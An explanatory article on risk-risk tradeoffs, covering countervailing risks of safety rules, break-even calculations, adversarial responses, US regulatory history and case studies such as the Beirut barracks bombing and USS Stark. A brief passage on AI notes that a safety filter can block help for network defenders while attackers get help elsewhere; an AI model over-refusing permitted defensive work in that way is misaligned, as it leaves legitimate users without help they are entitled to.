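# When a safety restriction raises exposure to a different threat

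## What it means for a safety rule to raise another risk

A safety restriction is a rule, lock, filter or limit that prevents harm by blocking or delaying an action. Examples include speed limits, pesticide bans, locked medicine cabinets and orders to keep a rifle unloaded. A restriction that prevents one kind of harm can make another kind more likely, sometimes for the people it protects and sometimes for others. Scholars of regulation usually call this a risk-risk tradeoff. In *Risk vs. Risk*, a book of American case studies on health and the environment, Graham and Wiener (1995) call the harm that a restriction aims to reduce the target risk. They call a different harm that the restriction makes more likely or more severe a countervailing risk.

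A short-lived British rule on tonsil operations shows how a safety rule can raise another risk. After the scandal over BSE, or mad cow disease, regulators in England worried that reused surgical instruments might spread variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the fatal human form of BSE, between patients. They replaced the reusable tonsil instruments with single-use ones. Lofstedt and Schlag (2016) report in *Risk-risk tradeoffs* that several hundred cases of excess bleeding and one death followed. The regulators withdrew the rule in less than a year. The bleeding had been observed, whereas infection from reused instruments was an unproven statistical possibility. The original worry was not foolish, given how terrible the disease is, but the single-use instruments carried a risk of their own.

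### Three conditions

A case fits this pattern when the restriction lowers the risk it targets, a different risk rises, and the restriction causes that rise. Each condition excludes cases that people easily confuse with the pattern.

A restriction that simply fails does not lower the target risk. If every driver ignores a speed limit, the road stays as dangerous as before and some money is wasted, but nobody has exchanged one danger for another. If the old tonsil instruments could not have carried the disease, the English rule would have been a failure of this sort, and a worse one than most, because it would have caused harm without preventing any. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) warn against the opposite mistake of thinking that a real target risk is enough to justify acting. Much of the argument over the 2003 invasion of Iraq was about whether Iraq had weapons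 of mass destruction. Even if it had, the war would have had other consequences, which would still have had to be weighed.

The ordinary cost of a safety rule is also different from a risk it raises, though the two are harder to tell apart. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, a 1998 article whose title uses the medical term for harm caused by treatment, Wiener imagines a country whose citizens shower every morning. The cost of showering is the time and hot water they could have used for something else. But people also slip or drown in the tub, and according to figures from the time, these accidents killed about 300 Americans a year and injured about 150,000. This danger is a countervailing risk, and it would remain even if hot water were free. Reducing the cost can even increase the risk, since someone who hurries to save time and water may be more likely to fall.

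Some economists convert the cost of regulation into deaths, reasoning that regulation makes people poorer and that poorer people die younger. Wiener treats this calculation separately from countervailing risk, because a rule that costs nothing can still have side effects. Vaccination, for example, may save money overall but make some people ill. Stern and Wiener also count costs and countervailing risks separately when weighing them against a measure's benefits. Inconvenience is not itself a countervailing risk, but it can become one. On most nights a locked medicine cabinet only inconveniences the nurses, but if a patient stops breathing and nobody can find the key, the lock puts a life at risk.

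Cause is the hardest condition to establish. Bad outcomes often follow safety measures because people adopt such measures where things are already going badly. Hospitals face the same difficulty when a patient gets worse after treatment. Wiener describes a Harvard study of more than 30,000 records from over 50 hospitals in New York State, which used trained reviewers and a protocol to distinguish harm caused by treatment from harm caused by illness. The researchers concluded that treatment had injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays, and they considered only about 5% of their judgements on cause to be close calls.

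Claims about the side effects of regulation often have little evidence behind them. Wiener, himself a leading proponent of the idea, warns in a footnote that he does not vouch for the examples on his own list and that some such claims are no doubt exaggerated. One example still in dispute is a ban on asbestos, which protects people from cancer but may also remove the best available lining for brake pads and so cause more road deaths. According to Lofstedt and Schlag, Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner objected in 2008 that nobody had supplied enough evidence of the extra deaths. Graham and Wiener replied that the critics had overlooked a longer discussion in the book and another in a 1991 federal court decision. A court's discussion can show that a worry was reasonable, but without a count of crashes the causal link remains a conjecture.

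A count of the harms a safety rule causes should also subtract the risk people would have faced without it. Workers who strip asbestos out of a building can get hurt, but they would have run some risk in whatever job they did instead, so the asbestos removal adds only the difference.

### Four types of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener classify countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. Esty summarises the four resulting types in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a 1996 review of their book.

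| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

The scheme covers any protective measure, including those that restrict nobody, and early car airbags fit two of its categories. Wiener cites US government figures from 1997 showing that driver's-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. This is an offset, because the device that saved some drivers in crashes killed others, about one for every 79 lives saved. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, about one death for every five lives saved. This is a transfer, because the airbags protected adults and put children in new danger.

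Limiting chlorine in drinking water would be a substitution. Chlorine kills germs in the public supply but slightly raises the risk of cancer, so a limit would lower the cancer risk and raise the risk of infection for everyone who drinks the water. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Susan Putnam and Jonathan Wiener concluded that the extra waterborne disease would probably far outweigh any gain. The tonsil rule was also a substitution, since it replaced a risk of infection with a risk of bleeding in the same group of patients.

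A rule that forbids police to chase suspects by car is an example of transformation. Wiener quotes press figures for California in 1994: 8,074 chases, of which 1,983 ended in collisions that killed 39 people, 12 of them bystanders. A ban would prevent deaths like these, but it would also let some suspects get away, and they may go on to rob people who were never near the road. The harm would change from a crash to a crime and fall on someone else. The figures don't show which risk is larger, because they cover the collisions but leave out any crimes that the chases prevented.

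The borders between the types depend on how finely one divides people up. If everyone in the car counts as a single group, the children's deaths become part of an offset. Who bears the new risk still matters, because rule-makers most easily overlook harm to outsiders. In Esty's account, Graham and Wiener attribute many regulatory mistakes to an "omitted voice", meaning that the people who bear the new risk fall outside the regulator's mandate, so nobody represents them in its decisions. Lofstedt and Schlag apply this to strict pollution rules in Europe and North America. When a factory moves to a country with weaker rules, its pollution moves with it, and the total may grow.

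Critics have called this approach biased against regulation. Lofstedt and Schlag report that Revesz and Livermore found its proponents focused on harmful side effects and ignored beneficial ones. Lofstedt and Schlag grant that this is partly true, and that the 1995 case studies leaned toward harmful side effects. Safety measures can also have beneficial side effects. For example, strengthening a building against bombs may also help it withstand a storm.

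*Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification* (Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk, 2025), a study of proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, is a more recent statement of the framework that counts co-benefits along with countervailing risks. It adds that finding a countervailing risk is not in itself a reason to leave the target risk alone. The new risk may be small by comparison, and where it is large, a different design may reduce both, as an airbag that adjusts to the passenger's size might. *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM* (Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener, 2026), a reply to critics, asks analysts to compare several options rather than only one measure with doing nothing.

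In *Redistributing Risk*, a 1985 essay, Whipple acknowledged that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk. Wiener thought it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, though he conceded that this is difficult to test.

### Accidents and attackers

Airbags and tonsil instruments injure people by chance, but an attacker looks for the weakness. Reasoning about a countervailing risk is therefore quite different when that risk is a deliberate attack.

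Suppose a fire rule requires warehouse staff to hold the back door open for ten minutes a day while they test the alarm. Ten minutes is about 0.7% of a day, so a flash flood that arrives at a random time has about a 0.7% chance of arriving while the door is open. A thief who has watched the building for a week can arrive during those ten minutes every time. The length of time the door is open is therefore a measure of the added danger only when the event is random.

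Stern and Wiener describe a spectrum of risks. At one end are earthquakes and asteroids, which do not react to precautions. Terrorists adapt to the defences they can observe. After airports installed metal detectors, they found other ways to attack planes, and after governments put concrete barriers around embassies, they used larger bombs. Stern and Wiener add that a US profile for screening visa applicants, which applied only to men, might lead al-Qaeda to recruit more women. Risks can also react without deliberate malice, as when disease-causing organisms evolve or law-abiding companies rearrange their business in response to a new regulation.

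Past frequency is a poorer guide to attacks than to accidents. Ten years of flood records help predict flooding in the eleventh if the weather and the building stay much the same. Burglary records reflect the doors and locks in use at the time, so a new rule that leaves a door open may make them obsolete. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC, 2018) notes in a workshop report that most conventional risk assessment involves no intelligent adversary, and that the attacks of September 2001 pushed analysts to extend their methods to include one. Computer scientists had been working on cyber attacks largely on their own.

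A restriction that creates an opening raises the risk of attack only to the extent that somebody is able and willing to use the opening. A potential attacker may not know about it, or may have no interest in what lies behind it, and then it can stay harmless for years.

Either accident or attack can be the target risk, with the other as the countervailing risk. American chemical plants disclose information about their hazards to help prevent accidents, but terrorists could use it to plan an attack. Withholding the information protects against terrorism but may make accidents more likely. Stern and Wiener suggest that limiting access to information about dangerous pathogens can hinder bioterrorists but make a natural outbreak worse. Guns in the cockpit might stop a hijacker, but they might also go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands. A rule that keeps weapons unloaded has the opposite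 effect, reducing accidental shots but slowing the defence, as with the sentries at the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983.

### AI terms and mechanisms

Limits on artificial intelligence (AI) can meet the same three conditions, and discussing them requires a few terms. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code, in response to a request. A safety filter is training, or a separate classifier, that makes an AI system refuse requests it classes as dangerous. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can run without the developer's filters on access, because its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available to download. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with software tools, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions.

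A safety rule can raise another risk in several ways. It can slow a guard's or crew's response. A lock can fail shut when somebody needs what is behind it, and a barrier against one danger can trap people with another. A signal that prevents collisions can reveal a target's location to an attacker. People who give up one hazard because of a rule may switch to a worse one. A safety filter can block help for people defending a computer network while attackers get help elsewhere.

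## How the trade-off is calculated

A restriction reduces overall risk when it prevents more harm than it adds. Each side of that comparison is a probability multiplied by a harm:

Net harm prevented per year = (fall in accident probability × harm per accident) − (rise in countervailing probability × harm per countervailing event)

Wiener similarly thinks regulators should maximize the difference between the risk they remove and the risk they add, rather than refusing to accept any side effects or ignoring them.

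Often the restriction doesn't cause the countervailing event by itself. A lock does not start fires, but it can stop people from dealing with a fire that started for some other reason. The rise in countervailing probability then depends on how often emergencies happen and on how much the restriction raises the chance that the response fails:

Rise in countervailing probability = emergencies per year × rise in the chance that the response fails

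The number of emergencies per year is usually the figure that nobody knows. One way round this is to leave it blank and work out what it would have to be for the two sides to cancel. The result is the break-even rate:

Break-even rate = (fall in accident probability × harm per accident) ÷ (rise in failure chance × harm per failed response)

If emergencies happen more often than the break-even rate, the restriction does more harm than good. An analyst therefore only has to judge whether the frequency is above or below that rate, without estimating it exactly.

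### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A factory has a fire-suppression system that floods a hall with gas. Staff sometimes set it off by mistake, and the gas suffocates people. The managers consider putting a lock on the controls.

The lock reduces accidents from 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years, to 0.005 a year. Each accident kills 2 people, so the lock prevents (0.02 − 0.005) × 2 = 0.03 deaths a year, or about one every 33 years.

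The lock also makes the system harder to use in a real fire, which raises the chance of a failed response from 0.1 to 0.4. A failed response kills 40 people, so the lock adds an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 deaths per fire. The break-even rate is 0.03 ÷ 12 = 0.0025 fires a year, or one fire every 400 years.

If a serious fire breaks out once a century, the lock adds 0.12 deaths a year and prevents 0.03, so the factory is better off without it. If fires come once in 1,000 years, the lock is worth having because it adds only 0.012 deaths a year, fewer than it prevents. Changing the other inputs one at a time also shifts the break-even rate.

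| Change to the example | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| No change | One fire in 400 years |
| The lock cuts accidents to 0.01 a year, not 0.005 | One in 600 years |
| Accidents are ten times as common, with and without the lock | One in 40 years |
| A failed response kills 400 people, not 40 | One in 4,000 years |
| The lock raises the failure chance to 0.15, not 0.4 | One in 67 years |

The managers can measure some of these inputs. With a few drills, they could estimate roughly how often people fail to open the lock in time. The frequency of serious fires is much harder to estimate. Suppose the factory has gone 30 years without one. If fires happen at the break-even rate of one in 400 years, the chance of such a record is about 93%. If they happen ten times as often, it is still about 47%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 400 years, the managers would need about 1,200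 years of records without a fire. A company with 100 factories could collect those in 12 years, but only if the factories all had the same fire risk.

A better design can make the unknown number matter less. Wiener and Graham describe the choice using a curve called the risk protection frontier, which shows the best combinations of protection against two risks that society can achieve with its resources. Making a rule stricter or looser moves society along the curve, while a new design can push the whole curve outward. Suppose that, instead of a lock, the managers fit a glass cover that anyone can smash. It cuts accidents to 0.006 a year and raises the failure chance only to 0.12. The cover saves 0.028 deaths a year, slightly fewer than the lock, but it adds 0.8 deaths per fire, compared with 12 for the lock. The cover is better than the lock unless fires happen less than once in about 5,600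 years.

### What the simple sum leaves out

The calculation so far treats the frequency of fires as fixed, which is reasonable for faulty wiring but not for arson. Suppose an arsonist gains V if the response fails, and loses C in effort and risk of arrest by attacking. He attacks when the chance of failure times V is greater than C. V therefore has to be more than 10 times C without the lock, but only more than 2.5 times C with it. An arsonist whose V lies between those two thresholds attacks only because the lock is there.

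Game theorists call this a sequential game. The factory moves first, and the arsonist sees its choice and responds. Before the managers can compare their options, they have to work out his best response to each. If an attack would not have happened without the lock, it adds 0.4 × 40 = 16 expected deaths rather than 12. One such attack every 533 years would cancel out the lives the lock saves. An estimate based on the factory's records, which show no past arson, would put this risk at zero.

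The same reasoning can favour a restriction. If the lock also stops an intruder from disabling the gas system, an attack is less likely to succeed and some arsonists may give up.

In some cases nobody can defend even a rough probability. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, and one response is to compare the options across a range of probabilities. Suppose fires might come anywhere from once in 50 years to once in 10,000. Fitting the lock could then cause a net 0.21 deaths a year at worst, while leaving it off could cause at most about 0.03. A manager who wants to keep the worst possible mistake small would leave it off. But this decision depends heavily on the range chosen. If the managers can rule out fires more frequent than one in 300 years, fitting the lock would cause a net 0.01 deaths a year at worst, and the same cautious manager would fit it.

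More research might narrow the range, but it takes time and money. Wiener suggests minimising the combined cost of analysing side effects and of the side effects that analysts miss. On that view, it can be sensible to stop research before the answer is certain.

The sum also leaves out who bears each risk. If the gas kills technicians and fires kill visitors, then at the break-even rate the technicians' expected deaths fall by 0.03 a year and the visitors' rise by 0.03. Total expected deaths stay the same, but the visitors have good reason to object. Consent also matters, and Wiener notes that workers who clean up contaminated sites may accept their risks more voluntarily than the people living nearby, and may be better compensated in advance.

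Deaths are simpler to add up than different kinds of harm. In *On the Relevance of Risk-Risk Analysis to Policy Evaluation*, a draft report for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Arnold (1995) doubted that the risks on the two sides were always comparable. He also criticized the usual focus on deaths because it generally leaves out illness and damage to nature.

### Why agencies overlook countervailing risks

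Government agencies rarely do even the simple version of this calculation, partly because most have narrow mandates. Lofstedt and Schlag describe two Swedish agencies, one for food and one for chemicals, that could not agree on how to regulate chemicals because they had different political mandates. A senior Swedish civil servant told Lofstedt that he found the idea of risk-risk tradeoffs logical, but that if his minister wanted to phase out a chemical, he would do all he could to get the bill passed, "whether it is completely sensible or not".

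The victims of a countervailing risk are also harder to recognize. If the factory's gas system goes off by mistake and kills two people, investigators will name them and the equipment in the accident report. But they may well attribute 40 deaths in a fire to the fire itself, and even if they notice the lock, they can't be sure that the response would have worked without it.

Safety tests sometimes fail to show whom a rule will harm. The US agency that required airbags based its estimates on engineering judgement and on crash tests with a dummy the size of an adult man. It did not anticipate that airbags would kill children, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation* (Abdukadirov, 2013), a study from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group.

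Abdukadirov adds that agencies on tight budgets prioritize writing new rules over reviewing old ones, and that looking for side effects would force them to make politically awkward choices. These arguments about incentives are plausible, but he acknowledges that no study has measured how often regulators face such trade-offs.

### How courts and the White House have used the idea

American courts have sometimes made agencies consider risks they had left out, but they were less demanding in the 1970s. When the EPA suspended two pesticides, aldrin and dieldrin, Shell objected that farmers would switch to another pesticide with the same cancer risk. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1975, reasoning that no law requires a regulator to address every hazard at once.

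*The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) recounts how some judges had taken a different view by the early 1990s. In 1991 an appeals court struck down the EPA's asbestos ban, partly because the agency had not considered whether the likely substitutes were toxic. The following year another court ruled for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, because the government had not adequately considered whether a stricter fuel-economy standard would push people into smaller, less safe cars. One judge dissented because, although he accepted that such risks could matter, he thought the agency had already considered this one and reasonably rejected it.

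Ozone near the ground damages the lungs, but it also blocks some ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. When the EPA set a limit on ozone, it claimed that the law didn't allow it to consider this benefit. In 1999 an appeals court called that reading "bizarre" and sent the question back to the agency. The EPA then studied the ultraviolet risk, and in 2001 it proposed to keep its limit because the added harm was negligible compared with the limit's health benefits. Randall Lutter, whose research industry groups had relied on to challenge the limit, argued that the agency had not given the evidence enough weight.

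The Supreme Court reviewed other parts of the same case in 2001 and confirmed that the EPA could not consider costs when setting these limits. In a separate opinion, Justice Breyer wrote that the agency could still consider whether a rule made people safer overall.

The White House has also tried to convert a rule's cost into deaths. In 1992 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' rules, held up proposed limits on more than 600 workplace air contaminants. According to Arnold, the limits would prevent 8 to 13 deaths a year and cost $163 million a year. OMB assumed that every $7.5 million of cost led to one death. On that assumption, the limits would cause about 22 deaths a year, more than they would prevent.

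Whether the rule saves lives on balance depends on the dollar cost assumed to result in one death. On these figures, the rule breaks even at one death for every $13 million to $20 million of cost. Arnold lists published estimates from $1.9 million to $33.2 million, which would mean the rule's cost causes between about 5 and 86 deaths a year. Richer people tend to be healthier, but Rascoff and Revesz note that this may be partly because illness reduces what people earn, in which case the cost of a rule would cause fewer deaths than the correlation suggests. After protests in the Senate, OMB let the rule go forward. Congress's audit office later found that OMB had misused the method, in part to get around a legal ban on weighing costs against benefits.

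### Are side benefits ignored?

Revesz and Livermore's complaint that risk-risk analysis overlooks helpful side effects goes back to an article by Rascoff and Revesz. One of their main examples is the US limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which targeted air pollution but also made exhaust less deadly in enclosed spaces. A 1994 study they cite found that accidental deaths from carbon monoxide fell by half between 1970 and 1987, even though one would have expected them to double given growth in the population and the number of cars. In another study, a modest carbon tax of $25 a ton also cut other air pollutants, a side benefit worth about $13 to $14 for each ton of carbon avoided.

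Rascoff and Revesz also argue that opponents of regulation use the method selectively. A company facing a new rule gains from delay, so it has a reason to sue over any side harm the agency missed. A group that wants a stricter rule usually gains nothing from delay, so missed side benefits seldom reach the courts. They trace the imbalance to the method's early use as a tool of deregulation, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and again after Republicans won Congress in 1994. They want agencies to keep using the method but to look for side benefits as carefully as side harms.

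Graham and Wiener gave a reason to expect more side harms than side benefits. The "omitted voice" lets well-organised groups push risks onto outsiders, and nothing comparable produces side benefits. Rascoff and Revesz reply that this covers only risks that lobbying shifts to different people. It cannot explain why a medicine or a chemical ban would have more bad side effects than good ones for the same people.

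Wiener argues that the method does not belong to one political side. Conservatives may worry about the side effects of environmental rules, while liberals worry about those of dams, police practices and harsh prison sentences. He points out that America's first modern environmental law was a response to the side effects of government projects such as roads and electrification. In his later work, he also counts side benefits.

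Another reply is that agencies already count the side benefits. Abdukadirov says they do this to strengthen the case for their rules. Lofstedt and Schlag suspect the same of European regulators, but their evidence is thin. It rests largely on a 2013 Swedish chemicals bill, whose analysis listed gains for health and innovation but did not discuss trade-offs. Rascoff and Revesz think agencies usually miss both kinds of side effects, and practice may well differ between agencies.

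The sum should include both, whoever is right about agencies. If the factory's lock also prevents tampering that would kill 0.01 people a year, it prevents 0.04 deaths a year in total instead of 0.03, and the break-even rate rises from one fire in 400 years to one in 300.

### US guidance today

Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that since 1993, federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules. OMB's instructions for these assessments are called Circular A-4. The 2003 version appeared while John Graham, co-editor of *Risk vs. Risk*, ran the OMB office that reviews regulations. In it, OMB warned that reducing one risk may increase another, and paired countervailing risks with "ancillary benefits", the term Rascoff and Revesz use for side benefits.

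Twenty years later, when Revesz held Graham's old job, OMB proposed to replace the pair with the phrase "additional benefits and costs". It reasoned that the difference between direct and indirect effects does not matter to the analysis. CEI objected that the proposal changed the substance as well as the wording. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text, so agencies are again using the older wording. The 2003 version, like OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), requires the same analysis for repealing a rule as for making one.

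In January 2026, however, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules, saying that the figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified. It said it would still estimate how much the rules cut emissions, but costs in dollars cannot be subtracted from benefits in tons of pollution. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) defends the EPA against some of the resulting criticism, pointing out that the Clean Air Act does not make its standards depend on comparing costs with dollar benefits. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* counts the decision among several that will leave policymakers and the public without detailed analysis of the risks of deregulation.

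### Chlorine and cholera in Peru

A well-known story about drinking water shows why analysts need to check the causal link before calculating the trade-off. Cholera broke out in Peru in January 1991, and by the end of September Peru had reported about 270,000 cases and 2,577 deaths. According to the story, Peruvian officials had stopped chlorinating the water because American studies linked chlorine by-products to cancer.

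In 1991, *Nature* ran an article headlined "Cholera Epidemic Traced to Risk Miscalculation". The Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth* repeated the claim in "Confronting cholera in Peru", which says that many Peruvian cities stopped chlorinating their water after the EPA published its studies. Graham and Wiener cited the *Nature* article in *Risk vs. Risk*, and Rascoff and Revesz repeated the citation even though they criticized the method.

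*The 1991 cholera epidemic in Peru* (2005) drew on earlier investigations in two cities, Trujillo and Iquitos, and on interviews with leading Peruvian experts on infectious disease. *The Peruvian cholera epidemic and the role of chlorination in its control* (Salazar-Lindo, Alegre and colleagues, 1993) reports that Peru's health ministry studied both cities' water systems in detail after the outbreak. The 2005 study found no evidence that anyone had decided to stop chlorinating for fear of cancer. It attributed the epidemic to poor sanitation, sewage that mixed with drinking water, and inadequate treatment and pipes.

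Interviews held years later could miss an informal decision by a local official. But the researchers also found that chlorination had been limited at best outside Lima, the capital, and a city that never chlorinated its water could not have stopped doing so. They thought concerns about the by-products had drawn attention away from the real obstacles to chlorination.

Stopping chlorination is still unsafe, since cholera spread in Trujillo, where the water had no chlorine. But the second half of the net-risk sum counts only the increase in probability that a restriction causes. If no restriction on chlorine led to the epidemic, that increase is zero, however many people died.

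## Rules that leave guards and crews slow to respond

An attack gives its defenders a limited amount of time. Before it runs out, a guard facing a speeding truck, or a crew facing an incoming aircraft, has to detect the attacker, recognise the approach as an attack, get permission to use force, and act. The defence can work only if

detection + recognition + permission + action ≤ time available

The time defenders have to respond is roughly the distance at which they can first see the attacker, divided by the attacker's speed. A safety restriction increases the time they need. An order to keep rifles unloaded means guards must load before they can fire, and a rule that a sentry must call an officer before firing adds a wait for permission.

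A delay of a few seconds changes the outcome of only some attacks. Suppose a guard needs 8 seconds to stop an intruder, and a rule about unloaded rifles raises this to 11. With or without the rule, he succeeds if the attack takes 30 seconds and fails if it takes 5, so the rule matters only when he has between 8 and 11 seconds. The break-even rate depends on how much the rule raises the chance of a failed response, which equals the chance that an attack falls in this range. That chance may be small for an intruder who knows nothing about the post, but an attacker who has watched the guards can plan an attack that leaves them between 8 and 11 seconds.

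Defenders can also give themselves more time to respond. A ditch or a sharp bend slows a truck, and a lookout farther down the road sees it sooner. Either would make an unloaded rifle matter less.

Removing steps from a guard's response is also dangerous. A guard needs time to recognize an attack because an approaching truck may be making a delivery. If he skips that step, he responds faster to attackers but is more likely to shoot a delivery driver.

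### The Beirut bombing

On 23 October 1983, a suicide bomber drove a truck into the headquarters of a US Marine battalion at Beirut's airport, and the explosion killed 241 American military personnel. The Marines were part of a multinational peacekeeping force in Lebanon. The fullest official account comes from the DOD Commission (1983), a Department of Defense panel that interviewed more than 125 witnesses. It is often called the Long Commission after its head, the retired admiral Robert Long.

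Each Marine at the airport carried a white card with rules on the use of force. The rules required men on guard to keep a loaded magazine in the rifle but no round in the chamber. The Marine commander set a stricter rule for posts inside the compound, where sentries had to keep magazines out of their rifles. He told the commission that he wanted to prevent accidental shots that might injure innocent civilians.

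He had good reason to worry about accidents. About 1,000 civilians worked at the airport, some 2,400 passengers used it each day, and roughly 3,000 vehicles came and went. He also believed that his force had to show restraint to remain neutral. The order plausibly prevented accidents, but the commission does not estimate how many. Every Marine the commission interviewed about the order expressed concern, though these interviews took place after the bombing, when the order's risks were obvious.

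At about 6:22 on a Sunday morning, the truck ran over the barbed wire at the edge of the compound and accelerated between guard posts 6 and 7. The sentry at Post 7 heard it cross the wire, saw it, and immediately suspected a bomb. He inserted a magazine, chambered a round, raised his rifle and took aim. By then the truck was inside the building, so he did not fire.

The commission puts the distance from the roadway to the building at about 330 feet. Eyewitnesses thought the truck was going faster than 35 mph. At a steady 35 mph, it would have covered that distance in about 6 seconds, though the actual time may have differed because the truck was accelerating and had to steer around obstacles. The guards would have had 9 seconds if it averaged 25 mph and 4.5 seconds if it averaged 50 mph.

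The sentry recognised the attack at once, had his rifle ready within seconds and came close to firing in time. If inserting the magazine took him three seconds, he could probably have fired a shot or two had the commander not ordered magazines kept out of rifles. He would still have had to chamber a round, because the general rule on the white card required an empty chamber.

### Would loaded rifles have prevented the disaster?

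The commission criticised the Marine commander for keeping the sentries' weapons unloaded, writing that he had "emphasized safety over security". This was a judgement about his priorities and does not establish that loaded weapons would have saved the people in the building.

To keep the truck from reaching the building, the sentry would have had to hit the driver while the truck was moving, and the truck would have had to stop in time. None of the guard posts had an anti-tank weapon. The bomb was equivalent to more than 12,000 pounds of TNT, and the commission believed that even an explosion in the roadway, 330 feet from the building, would probably have caused major damage and significant casualties.

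Stopping the truck outside might still have saved many lives, because the building's large covered courtyard confined the blast and made it far more destructive. But nobody can say how many people would have survived, and a bullet might not have stopped the truck.

The commission also found other causes. The commanders had let about 350 of the battalion's roughly 1,250 personnel live and work in one building. They had relaxed the prescribed alert measures, and one guard post was empty at the time of the attack. The commission could not determine whether the full measures would have prevented all or part of the disaster, but it did not rule this out.

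The Marines lost more time to poor intelligence than to their unloaded rifles. They had received over 100 warnings of car bombs since May, but none gave the time, place or method of this attack. After a bomb destroyed the US embassy in Beirut that April, the FBI worked out how the bombers had used bottled gas to enlarge the blast, but its report never reached the Marine commander. At about 5:00 a.m. on the day of the attack, more than an hour before the bombing, a sentry saw a yellow truck like the bomber's circle the parking lot and leave. It may have been the same truck, but he did not report it because it did not stop.

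Confusion over the rules may have slowed the guards too. After the embassy bombing, Marines guarding the relocated embassy offices received a separate blue card, which defined an attempt to break through a barrier as a hostile act. Marines at the airport kept the white card, under which they were to call local forces to help with their defence. Their guard instructions covered how to search vehicles at the gates, but not what to do about a truck that drove through the fence.

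The day after the bombing, the Marine commander asked for authority to fire on speeding vehicles that ignored signals to stop. The US European headquarters replied that the existing rules already gave him that authority. His superiors had therefore never intended one of the limits he thought he was under, and clearer wording could have removed it without making an accidental shot more likely.

The choice of building is a clearer example of a countervailing risk than the unloaded rifles. The Marines had come under artillery, rocket and sniper fire, and the headquarters was made of steel and reinforced concrete. Nobody had been killed or wounded inside it before the bombing. Gathering people there protected them from shells but meant that a single large bomb could kill hundreds. After the bombing, commanders made the opposite tradeoff by spreading their troops out, and some moved into structures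 that gave less protection from shelling.

### USS Stark: time that the crew did not use

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of its crew. The Stark never fired a weapon. Iraq, then at war with Iran and on fairly good terms with the United States, apologised. A week later, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1987) compared the attack with Beirut, where it said the rules on using force had not kept pace with the Marines' changing mission.

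Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack for the military. His report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with the opinions blacked out, gives a minute-by-minute account. Distances in the table are in nautical miles. The first distance comes from *Stark Report*, a 1988 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:58 | The Stark's radar detects the aircraft about 70 miles away |
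| 21:03 | An operator asks to send a standard radio warning at 43 miles, and the officer in charge of the watch answers "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns towards the ship at about 32 miles, but nobody in the control room notices |
| 21:07 | The aircraft fires its first missile, and the officer notices the turn |
| 21:08 | The crew sends two radio warnings, and the aircraft fires again |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

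The crew had about 11 minutes from detection to impact, far longer than the sentries in Beirut had, but spent most of it assuming the aircraft would fly harmlessly past. The captain had gone to his cabin. No one was staffing the position that controlled the ship's weapons, and the technician who operated its last-ditch anti-missile gun had gone to the toilet. When an officer went to take over the weapons console, he first had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair.

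The written rules required crews, before firing, to ask an unidentified aircraft for its identity and intentions, then take graduated action if it failed to answer. But a captain could use force against an imminent attack, and the rules stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The Stark's crew sent its first radio request only after the first missile was in the air. The rules can't explain that delay, because they called for the request much earlier.

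Three days before, another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, had responded differently when an Iraqi fighter came within 39 miles. Its crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the fighter, and put a missile on the launcher. The Coontz belonged to the same force in the Gulf, so caution in that force did not prevent an early response. The comparison is imperfect because the Iraqi pilot never turned towards the Coontz.

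The U.S. Naval Institute article nevertheless argues that being permitted to act is different from being expected to. In its account, commanders in the Gulf worried mainly about mines and political incidents, and nobody wanted to shoot down a friendly Iraqi aircraft by mistake. The Stark's crew had learned to regard Iraqi flights as routine. Admiral Bernsen, who commanded the American ships in the Gulf, expressed a similar concern after the attack. He says in The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) that the rules remain unchanged and adds, "We are not out here to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately."

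An atmosphere of restraint could well have made the Stark's crew slower to recognise the threat, but that is much harder to prove than the fact that the weapons console was unattended. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp blamed serious failures of command and thought the ship could have defended itself if the crew had used its weapons system properly. On this evidence, poor readiness explains more of the disaster than any restriction on firing.

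### USS Vincennes: a fast response to the wrong target

After the attack on the Stark, the military revised its rules to make clear that captains could act against hostile intent without waiting to be shot at. The earlier rules had already allowed this, so the revision changed the emphasis more than the authority, but emphasis can matter to a crew that has to decide within minutes.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Gulf when a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Its route would take it over the ship. The Vincennes shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

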